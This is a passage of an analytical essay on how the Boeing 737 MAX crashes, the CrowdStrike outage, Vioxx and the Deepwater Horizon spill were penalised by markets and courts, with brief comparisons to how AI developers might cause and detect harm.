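Boeing put the direct costs of the grounding at about $20 billion, including about $9 billion in compensation to airlines. At $10 million per life, close to the value US transport officials were using, the 346 deaths come to about $3.5 billion, which brings the total harm to $12.5 billion when added to the airlines' $9 billion. Valuing each death at $28 million, roughly what a Chicago jury awarded one victim's family in November 2025, raises the total to about $18.7 billion. Boeing therefore bore costs about equal to the harm or greater, before counting any lost sales. The share-of-harm formula is limited when a disaster is too large for the firm to pay for, but Boeing could pay for this one.

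Prevention would also have been cheap. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. That would have cost $280 million on an order of 280 aircraft, so training would have paid for itself on that order alone if it had lowered the chance of a $20 billion disaster by 1.4 percentage points. Comparing the two sensors mainly required a software change, which is how Boeing eventually fixed the problem.

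One possible explanation is that Boeing did not fear for its sales because its customers could not easily switch to Airbus. Airbus had sold its production of comparable aircraft for years ahead, so an airline that cancelled a MAX order would face a long wait for a replacement. It would also have to retrain pilots and mechanics, which would be expensive for an airline like Southwest that flew only 737s. Boeing already had several thousand MAX orders. In June 2019, while the aircraft was still grounded, the owner of British Airways signed a letter of intent for 200 more.

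The difficulty of leaving Boeing explains its customers' mild reaction better than it explains the aircraft's design. Most of Boeing's loss came from regulators grounding the 737 MAX, which kept Boeing from delivering it. Having customers who could not easily leave gave Boeing little protection against a grounding, and Boeing knew one could happen because regulators had grounded its 787 for about three months in 2013 over battery fires.

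Schedule pressure fits the evidence better. Boeing was trying to catch up with Airbus and had sold the MAX as an aircraft that existing 737 pilots could fly with hardly any new training. Any change that drew attention to MCAS threatened that promise. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the system, although a jury acquitted one of them in 2022. The people working on the MAX were certain to benefit soon from keeping to the plan, while any loss of reputation would come years later and fall mainly on shareholders.

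Even so, managers who saw a real chance of a $20 billion loss would probably have spent the money. They seem to have believed the chance was close to zero. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation of MCAS within seconds and correct it as they would other faults of the tail motor. It therefore gave the fault a severity rating that let MCAS rely on a single sensor. But in a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond and had judged the result catastrophic.

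The misjudgment of the risk was probably the main cause, and commercial pressure made that misjudgment easier to maintain. If so, a larger penalty might have done little good by itself. If managers wrongly put the probability of a $20 billion loss at one in a million, the expected loss is $20,000, and doubling the penalty raises it to $40,000. Neither amount would justify changing the aircraft. A larger penalty can still prompt a firm to check its estimate, but only if somebody inside the firm doubts the estimate and managers listen.

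### Boeing after the grounding

Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors, activate only once per event and never overpower the pilots' controls. It recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots, created a board safety committee, and made its engineers report to the chief engineer instead of to the managers of each aircraft programme. In December 2019 it dismissed its chief executive.

These changes did not prevent a different failure. Boeing had learned a good deal about the fault that caused the crashes but apparently much less about its factories. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it in place. Nobody died, but the FAA limited production to 38 MAX aircraft a month, and a group of experts found that Boeing's leaders and staff had different beliefs about safety. In December 2025 Boeing bought back Spirit AeroSystems,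 the supplier that built the fuselage.

The delivery figures of the two manufacturers show how much ground Boeing lost.

| Year | Boeing deliveries | Airbus deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 806 | 800 |
| 2019 | 380 | 863 |
| 2020 | 157 | 566 |
| 2022 | 480 | 661 |
| 2024 | 348 | 766 |
| 2025 | 600 | 793 |

The crashes do not explain the whole gap. The pandemic cut deliveries at both firms in 2020, and Boeing also had production faults on the 787 and a long strike in 2024. But customers came back. In January 2026 Boeing reported that it had won more net orders than Airbus in 2025, for the first time since 2018, and had a backlog of more than 6,000 aircraft. It also reported its first annual profit since 2018, because it sold a software business for about $10.6 billion. At the end of 2025 its share price was still about half its 2019 peak.

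The criminal case cost Boeing far less than the grounding. The 2021 settlement was $2.5 billion, mostly compensation to airlines, and the fine was only $244 million. Prosecutors decided in 2024 that Boeing had broken the terms, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty to fraud. A judge rejected that deal. In 2025 the government agreed to drop the case in return for $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and spending on safety. The judge criticised this deal too, but concluded he could not block it and dismissed the case in November 2025. The victims' families appealed.

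### How one file stopped millions of computers

After the first MAX crash, regulators had more than four months to ground the rest of the fleet, but CrowdStrike's customers had no such interval in which to act. The company sells Falcon, a program that watches business computers for signs of attack. Falcon runs partly in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer instead of a single program. CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon small files with new rules for spotting attackers.

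On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a file whose rules used 21 input values, but the program on customers' machines supplied only 20. When the program looked for the 21st, it tried to read memory outside the permitted area and Windows crashed. Many machines then restarted, loaded the same file and crashed again. An error in CrowdStrike's automatic checking program had let the update pass validation "despite containing problematic content data" (Gizmodo).

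CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed more than eight million machines, according to AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* (2025). Machines that could not start properly could not download the correction, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency call centres all lost the use of computers on the same morning.

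This is a correlated failure, in which one fault strikes many users at once. Suppose a company has 10,000 computers and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any day. If the failures are independent, about ten machines fail each day and staff switch to others. If one shared fault causes all the failures, all 10,000 machines fail together on one day in 1,000, on average, and none fail on the other days. The average number of failures is the same, but when the shared fault strikes, the company has no working machines to fall back on, and its suppliers may have none either.

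Correlation also makes a good record less informative. Millions of machines had run Falcon for months without trouble, but each new file is only one trial of whether a new file will contain an error, however many machines receive it. CrowdStrike had sent out several files of the same type since that March, and they caused no crashes because none of them checked the 21st value.

Similarly, when an AI developer replaces a model that it runs on its own servers, every business that has built a service on that model may receive the same new flaw. The developer can restore the old model faster than CrowdStrike's customers could repair their machines, but it can't undo what the new model did in the meantime.

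### Customers' losses and the contract caps

The outage cost US Fortune 500 companies an estimated $5.4 billion, Gizmodo reports. Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights and puts its losses at $550 million, partly offset by $50 million saved on fuel. The harm differed widely between customers hit by the same file. United Airlines had fully restored its systems by the morning of July 22, according to a court filing described in *Homesite asks court to rule United's CrowdStrike claim isn't covered* (Romero, 2026). Delta took longer, which gave CrowdStrike grounds to argue that Delta caused much of the damage itself.

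CrowdStrike's contracts limit what customers can recover. Associated Press' *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024) reports that CrowdStrike's lawyer put the company's liability to Delta at less than $10 million, which is under 2% of a $500 million loss. The seller of a widely used product has a strong reason to insist on such a cap, because one error could otherwise bring claims from thousands of customers. But the cap removes much of the legal incentive to prevent such errors.

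Delta has tried to get around the cap by alleging gross negligence (a failure to take even slight care), which courts are often unwilling to let a contract excuse. Delta argues that CrowdStrike would have found the error by testing the file on a single computer first. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta try to prove this, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). The judge also allowed a claim of computer trespass, but rejected the fraud claims about statements made before the companies signed their contract in June 2022. Delta had already withdrawn its product liability claim, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*.

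Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* presents the ruling as a sign that the cap will hold. That seems premature, since the judge decided only which claims could go forward. CrowdStrike told investors in its report for the quarter to April 2026 that the two sides were still exchanging evidence. A finding of gross negligence would show other software firms that a contract may not protect them from the financial cost of skipping a basic test.

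Passengers have recovered nothing from CrowdStrike. A federal court dismissed their suit in June 2025, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in May 2026. But Caulder (2026), in *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit*, reports that a judge revived some of their claims against Delta, which sold them their tickets. A business that builds its service on another company's AI model could end up in Delta's position, facing claims from its own customers while a contract limits what it can recover from the supplier.

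Insurance also covered part of the loss. United's cyber policy applied after the airline had borne the first $50 million of losses itself. Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026) reports that, according to United, seven insurers paid and only Homesite refused. Homesite alleges that United had already recovered some of its losses from unnamed third parties. A customer whose insurer pays has less reason to seek compensation from its supplier or replace it.

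### Why customers stayed

In the year after the outage, CrowdStrike kept about 97% of its subscription revenue from existing customers, nearly the same as before. Replacing Falcon means removing it from every computer, installing a rival's program and retraining the security staff, and the switch may leave gaps in protection. Rival products also run with deep access to Windows, so a customer could not be sure a new supplier was any safer.

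Contracts also make it hard for customers to leave. According to CrowdStrike's report for the quarter to April 2026, 42% of the revenue it had under contract but had not yet earned was due 13 to 36 months later. The company spreads the sales commission on a new customer over five years, partly based on how long customers usually stay. A customer angry about the July 2024 outage might have had a year or two left on its contract, and its anger may have faded by the time the contract came up for renewal.

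CrowdStrike used that time to offer affected customers extra products and flexible terms, often through a licence called Falcon Flex, which lets a customer commit to a total sum in advance and choose products over time. The offers cost CrowdStrike roughly $30 million in subscription revenue per quarter in late 2024, about 3% of the total. They also encouraged customers to install more of its software, which makes leaving harder. In August 2026 CrowdStrike reported that both of its retention rates had risen and that quarterly revenue was up 26% from a year earlier.

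### What the share price measures

CrowdStrike's shares closed at $343 the day before the outage, valuing the company at about $83 billion. They fell 11% the next day, or about $9 billion, and reached about $218 in early August, 36% below their close before the outage. Technology shares were falling generally, so the outage did not cause all of that drop. The price was back above $343 by November 2024. By November 2026, after a quarter the chief executive called the best in the company's history, CrowdStrike was worth about $235 billion according to 24/7 Wall St., nearly three times its value before the outage. 24/7 Wall St.'s *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal* (2026) reports that it had also agreed to buy another security firm, Zscaler, with its own shares.

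The first-day fall in CrowdStrike's market value was about 1.7 times the estimated $5.4 billion loss to Fortune 500 companies, so by that measure CrowdStrike bore more than the harm it did to them. The costs that followed were much smaller. If discounts, legal fees and other expenses had come to $50 million a quarter for two years, they would have totaled $400 million, or about 7% of those companies' estimated losses. In the quarter ending in April 2026, CrowdStrike recorded $18 million of expenses for the outage, and its insurers fully covered the few settlements it had offered customers.

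An event study uses the first figure because it measures what investors expect on the day. Investors seem to have expected far more customers to leave than did. The shares might have risen higher without the outage, so the recovery does not prove that the outage cost the company nothing. But a software executive will probably remember the episode as a few bad months followed by record growth, which makes it a weaker warning than the first day's fall suggested.

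CrowdStrike may still have recovered partly because it responded well. It admitted the error at once, published a technical account of the cause and helped customers with repairs. Boeing spent the months after the first MAX crash defending the aircraft, and then lost far more, partly because the MAX was grounded for 20 months while CrowdStrike's product was working again within days. Reputation may give a firm a stronger reason to recover quickly than to prevent the failure, which is little help when the damage is irreversible.

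### What CrowdStrike changed

CrowdStrike corrected its checking program, made Falcon confirm how many values it has before reading them, and hired outside firms to review its code. It also began sending out new rule files in stages, starting with its own machines and a small group of others, and gave customers more control over when to receive them. If the faulty file had gone first to 1% of the machines it eventually crashed, it would have stopped about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million.

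The company already released new versions of the Falcon program in this way. It had exempted the rule files because they contained data rather than code, and because customers pay for quick protection against new attacks. Boeing had likewise given MCAS a lower severity rating than its effects justified. Both disasters came through a part that engineers had classed as needing fewer safeguards, and the product's good overall reputation gave nobody a reason to re-examine that part.

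Microsoft also responded, although CrowdStrike had written the faulty file. It began working with security firms on ways to run their products outside the Windows kernel, so that an error would be less likely to crash the whole machine. This would reduce the harm from faulty updates by any security firm, and no single security firm could have made the change.

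## Vioxx: harm that was discovered years after the sale

Merck, a US drug company, sold the painkiller Vioxx for more than five years before concluding from a clinical trial that the drug caused heart attacks and strokes, whereas an airliner crash is news within hours. US regulators approved Vioxx in May 1999. By the time Merck withdrew it in September 2004, doctors had prescribed it to more than 80 million patients, according to Kravitz's *Author's Reply* (2006).

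### From approval to withdrawal

Older painkillers such as naproxen can cause bleeding stomach ulcers because they block an enzyme that protects the stomach. The same enzyme helps blood to clot. Vioxx (rofecoxib) does not block that enzyme, so it is easier on the stomach but does not reduce clotting as the older drugs do. Merck therefore had some reason to look for heart problems from the start.

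The first strong sign of harm came from VIGOR, a trial that Merck sponsored to show that Vioxx (rofecoxib) caused fewer stomach problems. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen*, by Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, reported the results in November 2000. Researchers randomly assigned 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to Vioxx or naproxen and followed them for a median of nine months. The Vioxx dose was 50 mg a day, twice the maximum recommended for long-term use. Patients on Vioxx had about half as many ulcers, bleeds and similar events as those on naproxen (2.1 versus 4.5 per 100 patients a year). But 0.4% of the Vioxx patients had a heart attack, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen.

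The article reported this as a lower rate of heart attacks on naproxen, and Merck argued that naproxen protects the heart. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether naproxen had prevented heart attacks or Vioxx had caused them. The full count was 20 heart attacks on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen, in groups of almost equal size. To account for the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks, but later studies estimated that it prevents about 14%.

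Merck sent the VIGOR results to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in June 2000, but the drug's label carried no warning about them until April 2002, as *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases* recounts. The evidence during that time was mixed. Pooled data from the randomised trials available by the end of 2000 pointed to about 2.3 times the risk of a heart attack on Vioxx, but researchers published that calculation only after the withdrawal. Other pooled results, which compared Vioxx with placebo or with painkillers other than naproxen, had found no significant difference.

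A trial called APPROVe settled the matter. Merck ran it to find out whether Vioxx could prevent polyps, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In it, 1,287 patients took 25 mg of Vioxx a day and 1,299 took a placebo, so naproxen could not explain a difference between the groups. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reported that 46 patients on Vioxx and 26 on placebo had heart attacks, strokes or other clotting events. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patients a year, a relative risk of 1.92 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11). Ten patients died in each group. The trial's outside safety board recommended stopping it about two months early, and Merck withdrew the drug.

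Bresalier and colleagues reported that the extra risk appeared only after 18 months. Merck later admitted an error in the statistical test used to support that claim, and the journal published a correction in 2006. The timing affects estimates of the total harm, because most people took Vioxx for much less than 18 months.

Those estimates vary widely. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, an article on ghostwriting in medicine, cites an estimate of up to 120,000 heart attacks and similar events in the United States, 40,000 to 60,000 of them fatal. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* gives about 100,000 heart attacks and only about 10,000 deaths. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) mentions a possible 1.3 million extra events worldwide, calculated by multiplying 80 million users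 by the 16 extra cases per 1,000 patients in APPROVe. This is probably far too high, since the APPROVe patients took Vioxx for 2.4 years on average.

*The Tell-Tale Heart* (Brownstein, Sordo and colleagues, 2007) lists about 107 million US prescriptions for Vioxx. If each lasted a month, Americans took the drug for about 8.9 million patient-years. At APPROVe's excess of 0.72 events per 100 patient-years, a rough estimate is 64,000 extra events. Many arthritis patients were older and sicker than the APPROVe volunteers, so the published US figures of 100,000 or more are plausible.

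### A harm hidden in a common illness

Almost a million Americans a year went to hospital with a heart attack at the time. Brownstein and colleagues point out that a doctor would have been very unlikely to link one of these heart attacks to a painkiller, and therefore to report it. Regulators relied mainly on such voluntary reports. Moslemzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that voluntary reporting systems miss more than 90% of serious drug reactions, and add that they are especially poor at revealing increases in common illnesses.

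Only a comparison of large groups can reveal such an increase, because the number of cases in any group also varies by chance. Suppose researchers follow n users of a drug and n similar people who don't take it for one year. Call the normal yearly risk of the illness b, and the proportional increase due to the drug e. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, they need roughly

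n = 7.84 × (2 + e) ÷ (b × e²).

If 10 in every 1,000 people would have a heart attack anyway, b is 0.01.

| Heart attacks per 1,000 users a year | Increase | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 2,400 |
| 15 | 50% | 7,800 |
| 12 | 20% | 43,000 |
| 10.5 | 5% | 640,000 |

Halving the size of an effect roughly quadruples the number of people researchers must follow to detect it. If a drug gave 2 in every 1,000 users a disease that hardly anyone else gets, there would be about five cases among 2,500 users, and doctors would soon become suspicious. But if the two extra cases per 1,000 were heart attacks, which people also have without the drug, researchers would need to follow 43,000 users and as many non-users to detect the increase.

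With APPROVe's figures, the formula gives about 3,500 patient-years in each group. The trial had 3,059 on Vioxx and 3,327 on placebo, so it was only just large enough to detect a near-doubling of risk. It would probably have missed a 20% increase, which would have meant thousands of heart attacks across millions of users.

Health records could have provided larger groups. Moslemzadeh and colleagues searched British general practice records for Vioxx users who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure. When they compared these patients with similar users who had not fallen ill, they found a significant extra risk with current use three years after the launch. A second method compared each patient's use of Vioxx just before the illness with their use in earlier months, and produced a signal after two years. That earlier signal is less convincing because use of a new drug grows quickly,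 so patients are more likely to have taken it recently than a year earlier even if it is harmless.

Brownstein and colleagues found that heart-attack admissions to two Boston hospitals were 18.5% higher while Vioxx was on the market and fell back after its withdrawal. Vioxx alone cannot explain an increase that large. Even in the peak year of 2001, the 25 million one-month prescriptions were enough for only about 2 million people at a time. At the rates in the APPROVe trial, those people would have had about 9,000 extra heart attacks, or roughly 1% of the national total. So if an alarm based on total admissions had flagged Vioxx as harmful, it would have been correct partly by luck.

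### What the delay was worth to Merck

Vioxx earned Merck $2.4 billion in 2003, according to mathbabe's *how big pharma cooks data* (2012), a blog post on a statistician's talk about the case. If sales in other years moved in line with US prescriptions, the drug brought in about $13 billion in total. Customers reacted only moderately to the early warnings. US prescriptions fell 22% between 2001 and 2003, while those for Celebrex, a rival drug of the same type, fell 13%.

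Investors reacted much more strongly to the withdrawal. Merck's shares fell by 27% that day, which cut its market value by about $27 billion. The drop reflected both the loss of future Vioxx sales and fear of lawsuits. The shares had regained their earlier price by the spring of 2007, helped by new products. That November, Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the patients' claims. It later paid $950 million in criminal and civil penalties over its marketing of Vioxx, and $830 million to shareholders who said it had misled them.

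These payments came so late that they would have counted for much less in a decision made at the end of 2000, after the VIGOR results were published.

| Payment | Year agreed | Amount | Value in 2000 at 10% interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 2007 | $4.85 billion | $2.49 billion |
| Government | 2011 | $0.95 billion | $0.33 billion |
| Shareholders | 2016 | $0.83 billion | $0.18 billion |
| Total | | $6.63 billion | $3.00 billion |

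On the same assumption about sales, Vioxx brought in about $9.8 billion from 2001 to 2004. If half of that was profit, Merck gained $4.9 billion by keeping the drug on the market, less than the $6.6 billion it eventually paid. But the profits came sooner. Discounted to 2000 at 10%, they were worth about $4 billion, more than the payments discounted at the same rate. At 5%, both were worth about $4.4 billion. The profit margin is a guess, and there is no sign that anyone at Merck made this calculation. Still, the example shows that delay alone can make a losing decision profitable, even when the firm is eventually caught.

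Merck also paid for only a fraction of the harm. If a life is valued at $5 million, 10,000 US deaths come to $50 billion and 50,000 deaths to $250 billion. The $6.6 billion Merck paid is 13% of the lower figure and less than 3% of the higher one. Merck was worth about $100 billion before the withdrawal, so it could have paid much more.

Delay weakens the incentive further for managers, who may have left before anyone discovers the harm. Suppose a manager has a 25% chance of leaving each year and cares only about losses that occur while still employed. The chance of still being there after four years is 0.75⁴, or 32%. If the manager also discounts future losses at 10% a year, a loss four years away counts for 22% of its size, compared with 68% for a shareholder who discounts at the same rate and keeps their shares. Edward Scolnick, Merck's head of research at the time of VIGOR, left that post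 at the end of 2002, almost two years before the withdrawal. The chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, stayed until May 2005.

### What the lawsuits revealed

Lawsuits can affect a firm's reputation as well as its finances. Shapira (2016), in *Reputation Through Litigation*, argues that when bad news breaks, the public soon learns what happened but not how it happened. Courts can force a company to hand over internal documents that show what managers knew and when. Customers and investors can then correct their first judgment. People at first accepted that Odwalla could not have foreseen the contamination of its juice, but documents from the lawsuits later showed that managers had known of the danger. Like Goldberg and Zipursky, Shapira concludes that market pressure would work less well without lawsuits.

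Merck at first refused to settle the Vioxx lawsuits. Prospect's *How Merck made a killing* puts the resulting record of emails, memos and reports at 20 million pages. In a March 2000 message, Scolnick told colleagues that the heart problems were clearly there and came from the way the drug worked. Merck maintained that later evidence had persuaded its scientists of the naproxen explanation.

The published article on the VIGOR trial counted 17 heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx and left out three others. Including them raises the relative risk from 4.25 to 5.0. The Canadian medical journal CMAJ reported that a Merck memo, which emerged in a lawsuit in November 2005, indicated that at least two of the article's authors had known of the three heart attacks more than four months before publication. The memo prompted the leading medical journal that had published the trial to question it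 publicly. Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen wrote in the journal's notice, *Expression of Concern*, that the omission cast doubt on some of the article's conclusions. Merck replied that the three heart attacks had occurred after a cut-off date set in advance and did not materially change the conclusions.

The missing heart attacks had been public for almost five years, however, when the lawsuit drew attention to them. According to CMAJ's timeline, Merck reported them to the FDA in August 2000, and the FDA posted a review listing all 20 heart attacks in February 2001. The memo added evidence of who had known, which is the kind of information Shapira expects from litigation.

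Like the courts, a committee of the US Congress obtained such evidence, getting more than 20,000 pages from Merck about how it had marketed Vioxx (Waxman, 2005, *The Marketing of Vioxx to Physicians*). Some revelations came as late as 2009, when an Australian court heard that Merck had drawn up a list of critical doctors to "neutralise" or "discredit" (Moynihan, 2009, *Court hears how drug giant Merck tried to “neutralise” and “discredit” doctors*).

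The documents came too late to protect any Vioxx patient, because the main wave of lawsuits came after the drug was withdrawn. They also seem to have done little lasting damage to Merck's business. Its share price roughly doubled between late 2004 and the settlement, while damaging documents were coming out. Merck also still appealed to its reputation. In *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, Heinley (2006) denied on the company's behalf that it had acted improperly and said it had a reputation for putting patients first.

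Merck also won four of five federal trials and seven of eleven state trials, according to Chemistry World. The statistics helped Merck because a plaintiff usually has to show that the product more likely than not caused the injury. With a relative risk of 1.92, about 48% of the clotting events among Vioxx users were due to the drug (0.92 ÷ 1.92), and nobody could tell which ones. A drug that nearly doubles the risk of a common illness can therefore harm thousands of people while each of them struggles to prove a case.

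Shapira acknowledges that information from court cases may come out when few people still care about it, and that settlements keep much of it private. The Vioxx case supports the argument's account of how the public learns about a company's conduct. It is weaker evidence of deterrence, unless executives at other companies saw what happened to Merck's emails and responded by taking more care over patient safety rather than over what they wrote in emails.

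### AI harms with the same structure

An AI model could do harm in the same way by slightly increasing the rate of a problem that is already common, such as depression, poor medical decisions or security flaws in software. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's users would become depressed in a given year anyway, and using the chatbot raises that to 5.05%. With 500 million users, that is 250,000 extra cases a year. By the formula above, researchers would need to follow about 3 million users and 3 million comparable non-users to detect the increase.

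AI developers have a great advantage over Merck because they can randomly give different versions of a model to millions of users at little cost and compare the results. But their records contain conversations, not diagnoses, so developers can detect a change in health only if someone links the two kinds of record. Comparing versions also misses any harm that all of them cause equally. Detecting that harm requires a comparison with people who never use AI, and they may soon be too few or too unusual to serve as a comparison group. A developer may also replace a model before a slow effect appears, and many people use several firms' models, which makes it harder to tell which one caused a harm.

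Some harms from chatbots are easier to trace than harms from a drug, even though the outcome is common. A heart attack leaves no record of what caused it, but if a user dies by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, the logs may show what it told them. A family, a journalist or a court can examine those logs, although the logs can't show what would have happened without the chatbot.

People would notice the damage from a large cyberattack, a power grid failure or an engineered epidemic at once, because it would stand out from the background rate. They might still take months to establish that an AI model had contributed, or which one. Other failures can stay hidden because nobody has looked for them. For example, a coding model may have introduced a software flaw that nobody has yet exploited, or old logs may contain misconduct that the developer finds only when it searches them.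 Finding these failures takes inspection rather than a larger sample, since a single confirmed case is enough to reveal the problem.

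## Deepwater Horizon and the PG and E wildfires: harm to outsiders, up to and beyond the firm's value

Vioxx harmed the patients who took it, and they could stop taking it once they knew of the danger. Oil spills and wildfires mostly harm people who have no such choice. A fisherman whose waters are polluted may never have bought anything from the oil company, and a family whose house burns down because of a faulty power line usually cannot switch to another electricity company. These victims depend on the law, or on investors, staff and officials who take their side.

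### Whose harm costs a firm its reputation

Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, studied 478 cases between 1980 and 2000 in which the press reported that a company had broken environmental rules. Their event study compared each company's loss in market value over the two days around the first report with the fines, damages and clean-up costs that followed. The losses were significant, but about equal to what the companies paid in legal penalties, and they were larger where the penalties were larger. Investors seem to have estimated the legal bill and added almost nothing for lost business.

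Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, reproduced this result with the original data and then tested it on more recent violations. Share prices fell less in the newer cases, and the reputational penalty was again too small to distinguish from zero.

Companies that deceive their own investors fare much worse. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, followed 585 companies that the US stock market regulator pursued between 1978 and 2002 for false financial statements. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company, and the reputational penalty was more than 7.5 times as large. For each dollar by which a company had inflated its market value, it lost that dollar when the deception was revealed, plus 36 cents in legal penalties and $2.71 in lost reputation.

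Fraud and pollution differ in more than their victims, however. A company that has lied in its accounts gives investors reason to doubt every other number it publishes, while a company that has polluted does not. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2015) offers a closer comparison, using companies that UK financial regulators punished between 2001 and January 2011. The regulators usually kept an investigation secret until it was over, then announced the misconduct, the fine and any compensation on the same day. Investors rarely sued afterwards. The share price that day therefore reflected nearly all the news about the case, whereas in the US the news often comes out in pieces over several years.

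Of 341 announcements, 83 concerned listed companies or their subsidiaries. Armour and colleagues kept 40 of these, after removing cases in which the news had leaked, other news could have affected the share price or the amount of compensation was unknown. In 26 cases the company had harmed its customers or investors, for example by selling people unsuitable financial products. In the other 14 it had harmed third parties, for example by failing to check whether clients were laundering money. The table gives average effects over three days as a percentage of the company's value.

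| | Customers or investors harmed | Third parties harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Change in share price | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fine | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Compensation | 0.18% | 0% |
| Change not explained by payments | −2.31% | +0.43% |

So a company worth £10 billion that had harmed its customers would lose £262 million. Fines and compensation account for £31 million of that, and the remaining £231 million is the reputational penalty. Companies that had harmed third parties paid larger fines relative to their value, yet their shares rose slightly, by an amount that is not statistically significant.

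The likely reason is that customers use a scandal to predict how a firm will treat them. A customer who learns that a bank sold others bad pensions has reason to expect the same, and will leave or demand better terms. If the scandal is instead that the bank let criminals launder money, customers learn nothing bad about their own pensions. They might still leave out of principle, or because they suspect that a bank careless about one thing is careless about others, but the share prices suggest that few do.

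There are only fourteen cases, and all of the misconduct was minor compared with a catastrophe. The average payment in the whole sample was 0.26% of the company's value. The environmental sample is much larger, but it also consists mostly of ordinary violations, so neither study rules out that a sufficiently shocking disaster would drive away a firm's customers even if it didn't harm them.

In a column for VoxEU, Armour and colleagues conclude that legal penalties should be much larger for harm to third parties, because reputation adds nothing to those penalties. Fines can change behaviour. Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied water pollution by US pulp and paper mills and found that one additional fine cut violations across a state by about two-thirds in the following year, mostly because mills learned from fines on others that the regulator was serious. But a mill can pay such a fine and keep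 operating, while a company that causes tens of billions of dollars of harm may be unable to pay for it.

### The decisions before the Deepwater Horizon blowout

On April 20, 2010, gas rose from a well BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig BP had hired from Transocean. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. The well was about six weeks behind schedule and more than $58 million over budget, and each extra day cost BP roughly $1 million.

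Several of BP's choices in the last few days had saved time. BP used six centralisers, devices that hold the steel pipe in the middle of the hole so that cement can flow evenly around it, although Halliburton, the cement supplier, had calculated that it should use 21. BP also sent home a crew that had flown out to test the finished cement, skipping a test that would have cost about $128,000 and taken up to half a day. A pressure test then gave readings that should have alerted BP's and Transocean's staff that gas could enter the well. They explained the readings away and began replacing the heavy drilling fluid with seawater, which was too light to hold the gas down.

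The blowout eventually cost BP about $65 billion, so an extra day of checks would have paid for itself if it had lowered the chance of a blowout by 1 in 65,000. As with the 737 MAX, the decision-makers do not seem to have thought that a disaster was a real possibility. BP also had a bad safety record by then. An explosion at its Texas City refinery had killed 15 workers in 2005, but BP still acquired drilling rights and found partners for new wells.

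### A liability cap that BP did not use

The law nominally exposed BP to far less than $65 billion. The US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 limited a company's liability to $75 million in damages plus cleanup costs. That limit is about 0.4% of the harm to nature alone, which economists later valued at $17.2 billion. But in October 2010 BP (2010) told the federal court in New Orleans that it would waive the limit and pay all legitimate claims, and that it had already paid many times $75 million. BP also urged its partners, which had not waived the limit, to do the same.

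The waiver was probably less generous than it looks. The cap does not protect a company that was grossly negligent or broke federal safety rules. BP denied gross negligence in the same filing, but the judge found it grossly negligent in 2014. BP also had a lot to lose politically. It was one of the largest producers in the Gulf, needed government permits to drill there, and faced proposals in Congress to raise the cap retroactively. Before the waiver, it had set up a $20 billion compensation fund under pressure from the Obama administration, as Claims Journal (2010) reported.

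This pressure was partly reputational, but it came from officials rather than buyers. Officials could act on their low opinion of BP because the company needed their permission to operate. The government later barred BP from new federal contracts for 16 months. An AI developer that needs no licence and sells little to the government would have less reason to give up a liability cap.

Drivers punished BP a little. In the month after the spill began, its US petrol stations sold about 4% less fuel, and their margins fell by about 3 cents a gallon. Independent businesses owned most of these stations, so much of the loss did not reach BP.

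### What the spill cost BP and everyone else

BP's legal bill grew for years. In 2012 it pleaded guilty to 14 criminal counts and agreed to pay $4 billion. It also faced fines under the Clean Water Act, which are set per barrel, and the judge put the spill at 3.19 million barrels. The maximum for ordinary negligence at the time was $1,100 a barrel, or $3.5 billion in total. Gross negligence raised the maximum to about $4,300 a barrel, or $13.7 billion. BP settled for $5.5 billion in July 2015 as part of an $18.7 billion deal with the federal government and the Gulf states. Investors welcomed the deal despite its record size (Bawden 2015, *Gulf of Mexico oil spill*).

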